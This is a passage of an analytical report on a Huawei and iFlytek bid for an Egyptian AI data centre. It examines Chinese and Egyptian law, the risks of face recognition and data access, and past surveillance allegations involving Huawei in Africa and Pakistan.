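China's legislature adopted the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017) on 27 June 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in Murray Scot Tanner's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (WITA). Intelligence agencies may also require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to the China Justice Observer (2020). Other articles let the agencies work in China and abroad, and set penalties for obstructing them.

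Tanner notes that the 2017 law obliges organisations to help with the state's own intelligence work, whereas China's earlier Counterespionage Law mainly required them to protect national security and stop spies. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* adds that the agencies' legal role includes supporting Communist Party rule and the state's economic and social interests. That mandate is broad and could cover an Egyptian tender.

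On paper, the law requires intelligence work to be lawful and respect human rights, and it bars officials from exceeding their powers or leaking commercial secrets and personal information. It does not mention back doors, which are hidden ways into a product, and no article expressly orders companies to hand over foreign customers' data. But it also does not require a judge to approve requests or give companies a procedure for refusing them.

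Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued in an opinion for Huawei that Chinese law does not let the government force equipment makers to install back doors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the Communist Party does not depend on the wording of statutes and that a company has no independent court to protect it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he would refuse such a request. There is no publicly confirmed case of Huawei handing over a foreign customer's data under this law, but the law also requires people to keep intelligence work secret.

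The two legal systems therefore differ mainly in oversight. Microsoft fought an American warrant in open court for more than four years, and no Chinese company is known to have done anything similar over an intelligence request. But neither country's law rules out foreign access to Egyptian data. Encryption keys held by Egypt, Egyptian administrators and a closed network would protect against access by either government, because the supplier would be unable to reach the data.

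### Egypt's data protection law

Egypt enacted its Personal Data Protection Law, Law No. 151, in July 2020. It generally requires consent or another legal basis for processing personal data, limits processing to a stated purpose, and gives people the right to see and correct their data. Organisations must report a breach to the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Center, within 72 hours. Biometric data, such as face scans, count as sensitive, so an organisation needs a licence and usually the person's written consent to use them.

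Most of Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law had little practical force for five years because the communications minister had not issued the detailed regulations. These appeared in the official gazette on 1 November 2025, although Baker McKenzie's *Regulations issued under the Personal Data Protection Law* notes that the public did not see them until 25 December. The law gave organisations a year from the date of issue to comply. The *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026) from Masaar, an Egyptian digital rights group, still gave 1 November 2026 as the deadline when it was published on 11 November. The obligations had therefore been fully in force for about five weeks by 5 December 2026.

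The law gives the regulator 90 days to decide on a complete licence application, but the regulations give it 90 working days, according to Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026). A company that applied on 1 July should have had an answer by 29 September under the law, but under the regulations it could have waited until early November, after the compliance deadline. If the regulator does not answer, the application counts as rejected. A private operator such as Vodafone would need to allow for this delay.

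A civilian AI service would need a licence to send personal data abroad, and the destination country would normally have to protect the data at least as well as Egypt does. In the translation by the law firm Andersen, *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2026), a cross-border flow includes displaying, retrieving or processing data from outside the country. An engineer in Shenzhen or Seattle who opened a patient's file to trace a fault could therefore need the regulator's permission, even if the file stayed on a server in Cairo. The regulations cover AI training only briefly. Baker McKenzie reports that companies must follow "locally, regionally and internationally recognized principles" and avoid harming the people whose data they use.

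The law's exemptions remove much of its protection for data the government is likely to use under the tender. The law does not apply to personal data held by "national security authorities", which it defines as the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority, an anti-corruption body. Those authorities can also exclude other data. Egypt's interior ministry runs the civil registry, so the population records that Huawei and iFlytek proposed to search would probably be exempt automatically.

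It is less clear how the law applies when a contractor processes the data. In Andersen's translation, the law exempts data that the security authorities hold, while the Library of Congress (2020) says it exempts data that they "require". Under this second, wider reading, a company could stop applying the law to records as soon as the police asked for them. The authorities can also have the regulator order a company to change, erase or hide data on national security grounds.

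Egypt's data protection and cybercrime laws restrict companies much more than they restrict the state. Masaar's *Personal Data Protection Law* argues that legislators should have exempted only some types of information instead of whole institutions. Access Now's *Egypt’s new data protection law* (2020) says the regulator is not independent, because its board must include representatives of the defence ministry, interior ministry and intelligence services. It also points to the 2018 Cybercrime Law, which requires telecom companies to store data on users' online activity for 180 days and give the authorities access.

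Huawei already presents itself as a company that can help customers comply with the data protection law. On 26 October 2026, its cloud business and Fixed Solutions held a forum on compliance in Cairo, and the regulator took part, according to the Egyptian newspaper Youm7. Speakers discussed how local cloud infrastructure could support data protection. The regulator, which will issue licences, was therefore appearing at a supplier's sales event six days before the deadline, although regulators often attend industry events.

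### What Huawei and iFlytek proposed

The Next Web reports that the recognition software in their joint offer would check vehicles and people against a national population database. The documents call the monitoring screen "situation awareness" and describe it as a "one screen panoramic view of the city". It is not known whether Egypt asked for these functions or Huawei added them to make the bid more attractive.

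A face recognition program finds a face in an image and converts its features into a list of numbers. It then compares that list with the lists for stored photographs and reports the photographs that match closely enough. The operator sets how close a match must be. Requiring a closer match reduces false matches but causes the program to miss more of the people the operator is looking for.

The number of these errors depends heavily on the size of the database. Suppose the program confuses two strangers once in 100 million comparisons. A search through 100 million Egyptians would still produce one false match on average. If cameras checked a million faces a day against the whole population, they would produce about a million false matches a day. Checking the same faces against a list of 10,000 wanted people would produce about 100. Officers could use other evidence to rule out many false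 matches, but searching the entire population exposes far more innocent people to suspicion.

Storing the faces would take very little of Huawei's hardware, though analysing the video takes many more chips. If the program represents each face as 512 two-byte numbers, 100 million faces take up about 102 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of two 950DTs.

One slide's examples of "basic video applications" carry the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. This suggests that Huawei took the examples from systems made for Chinese police, or at least used them to show what it could do. It does not show that the ministry helped write the bid or would receive Egyptian data.

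iFlytek's record adds to the concern. The reason for its Entity List designation in October 2019 was its alleged part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in western China. Two years earlier, Human Rights Watch had reported from police documents and company material that iFlytek supplied voice-recognition systems to police there. The listing is an American government decision, not a court verdict, but the earlier research gives it some independent support.

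### The objection to the use

The Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, objects to the bid in its newsletter, *AI for Individual Rights*. It argues that Egyptian officials already monitor and suppress dissent, and that more computing power would let them do so faster and with more sophisticated tools. It also warns that such deals could spread Chinese technology and standards among repressive governments. Choosing an American supplier would remove the concern about Chinese influence but could leave Egyptian dissidents just as exposed to surveillance and repression.

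Egypt's recent history supports the objection. During protests in September 2019, police in Cairo stopped people and searched their phones, and the authorities arrested more than 2,000 people. Officers could check only the people they stopped. Cameras and a population database would let them identify people from recordings weeks later, including passers-by. People who know this may stay away from a lawful meeting even if nobody is watching the recording.

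Western companies have supplied much of Egypt's surveillance equipment. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president. It found attempts to infect the phone with Predator, spyware developed in Europe, and concluded with high confidence that the Egyptian government was responsible. The researchers traced part of the attack to network equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company with American owners. The US put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 over the use of its products in Egypt, and removed it that October after the company promised to leave countries it considered undemocratic.

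Honeywell won the contract for a city-wide security system in Egypt's New Administrative Capital. The plans included more than 6,000 cameras and software to monitor crowds and flag suspicious behaviour. The Huawei bid would therefore extend surveillance capabilities that Egypt has already bought from an American company.

Access Now called on Egypt to repeal the security exemption and the Cybercrime Law. These changes would matter whichever chips Egypt bought. A foreign supplier could also refuse to include recognition software, but Egypt could then buy the software elsewhere and run it on the same machines. A general-purpose AI chip can analyse a hospital scan or a protester's face, so limits on the hardware would not work unless somebody checked what ran on it.

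### The state's reasons

The Egyptian government is not known to have publicly defended the recognition functions in the bid, so the case for them has to be inferred from its wider security concerns. Bombers killed more than 40 people at two churches in April 2017, and attackers killed more than 300 at a mosque in North Sinai that November. A system that found a suspect's car on the way to such a target could save many lives. Police could also use it to look for stolen vehicles or missing children, and a single screen could help ambulance and traffic services respond to an accident.

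Other uses would need no surveillance. Azzam lists healthcare, education, agriculture, manufacturing, energy and public utilities among the possible applications. A ministry could use the same chips to read medical images, forecast water demand or answer citizens' questions through Karnak. Better population records could help officials find families who qualify for benefits and remove duplicate claims.

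These are good reasons to build a data centre, but they do not require every camera to search the whole population. Police looking for a kidnapped child need that child's photograph and perhaps a list of suspects. Egypt could have most of the benefits with much less risk if it kept civilian and police systems apart, required a judge's order for searches of the population database and recorded every search. The tender is not publicly known to include any such limits.

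No limits on use are known for an American offer, so it would not necessarily be stricter. US licensing officials may consider human rights when reviewing applications, but they have published no conditions for Egypt. Conditions meant to keep chips away from China would not stop the Egyptian police from using the chips on Egyptians.

### The African Union case

The best-known allegation of data theft linked to Huawei equipment concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. from 2012 to 2017. Its sources, unnamed people inside the organisation, said technicians had noticed heavy traffic when the offices were empty. The African Union replaced the servers.

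China's ambassador called Le Monde's report absurd, and the head of the African Union Commission denied any spying. Le Monde did not accuse Huawei of carrying out the transfers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, later used published material to show that Huawei had supplied much of the building's technology. Huawei said that if there was a leak, it did not come from its equipment. The African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019.

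In December 2020 Reuters reported, citing an internal African Union memo, that suspected Chinese hackers had been copying footage from the building's security cameras. Japanese cybersecurity specialists had alerted the organisation. China denied involvement, and Reuters attributed the theft to hackers, not to Huawei. The report makes Chinese spying on the building more plausible but does not prove the earlier story. Nobody has published network records or a forensic report that could settle whether that story is true.

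Egypt needs somebody independent of the supplier to monitor the traffic leaving the data centre. If Huawei staff or an American contractor ran both the servers and the monitoring system, Egypt might never notice a data transfer.

### Uganda, Zambia and Pakistan

The reports from Uganda and Zambia are closer to what rights groups fear in Egypt. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had personally helped security officials in both countries spy on opponents. In Uganda, the employees allegedly used spyware to get into opposition politician Bobi Wine's WhatsApp group, after which police stopped planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, the employees allegedly helped the authorities find the people who wrote for a critical news site. The newspaper relied largely on senior security officials who had worked with the Huawei staff.

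Huawei said its internal investigation found no such activity by its employees, and both governments rejected the allegations. But a spokesman for Zambia's ruling party told the newspaper that the telecom regulator worked with Huawei to track down people who spread what he called fake news. The reporters found no evidence that the employees had acted for Beijing or that Huawei's executives in China knew. They also did not find that Huawei's technology was specially suited to the task, and their evidence is more about help from technicians than hidden features in the equipment.

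After deadly protests over Wine's arrest in November 2020, Ugandan police said they had used their camera network, which they had already confirmed Huawei supplied, to help track suspects. Some of those suspects may have committed violent crimes, but the episode shows that a government can buy a system to fight crime and then use it after political protests, without any help from China.

In 2019 the BBC reported that staff of a police camera project in Lahore, Pakistan, had found Wi-Fi cards in equipment cabinets that Huawei had installed. Huawei removed the cards at the request of the authority running the project. It called the matter a misunderstanding and said the cards were for diagnostic information. The project's managers acknowledged that the bidding documents mentioned the cards, but someone involved told the BBC that the reference was obscure. The BBC did not report that anyone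 had used the cards to steal data. Egypt could avoid the same dispute by requiring a list of every wireless device and remote connection and having its own engineers inspect the cabinets.

### Studies of "safe cities"

"Safe city" is Huawei's name for packages of cameras, networks and control rooms for police. In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 73 agreements for such projects in 52 countries, using public sources. It found that most buyers were countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, did not consider fully free. The count includes announced deals, so some systems may never have worked as planned.

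The same researchers questioned Huawei's claim that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the areas covered by its Kenyan system. Kenyan police figures showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi that year and an increase in Mombasa. Those figures cover whole cities, including districts without cameras, so they do not exactly test Huawei's claim. But Huawei's own before-and-after figure is also weak evidence, because crime can change for many other reasons. Egypt should ask for results from comparable areas with and without cameras before it pays for a similar system.

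Steven Feldstein's 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, based on news articles, company material and other public sources. Huawei supplied the technology to at least 50 countries, and American companies supplied it to 32. Feldstein did not separate lawful from abusive uses, so his figures measure how widely the technology has spread but not how much harm it has done.

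In a 2023 study, the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Andrew Kao used trade deals to examine which countries buy surveillance AI and when. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find the same bias in AI imports from the United States. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the study does not establish that the technology caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive may want more cameras.
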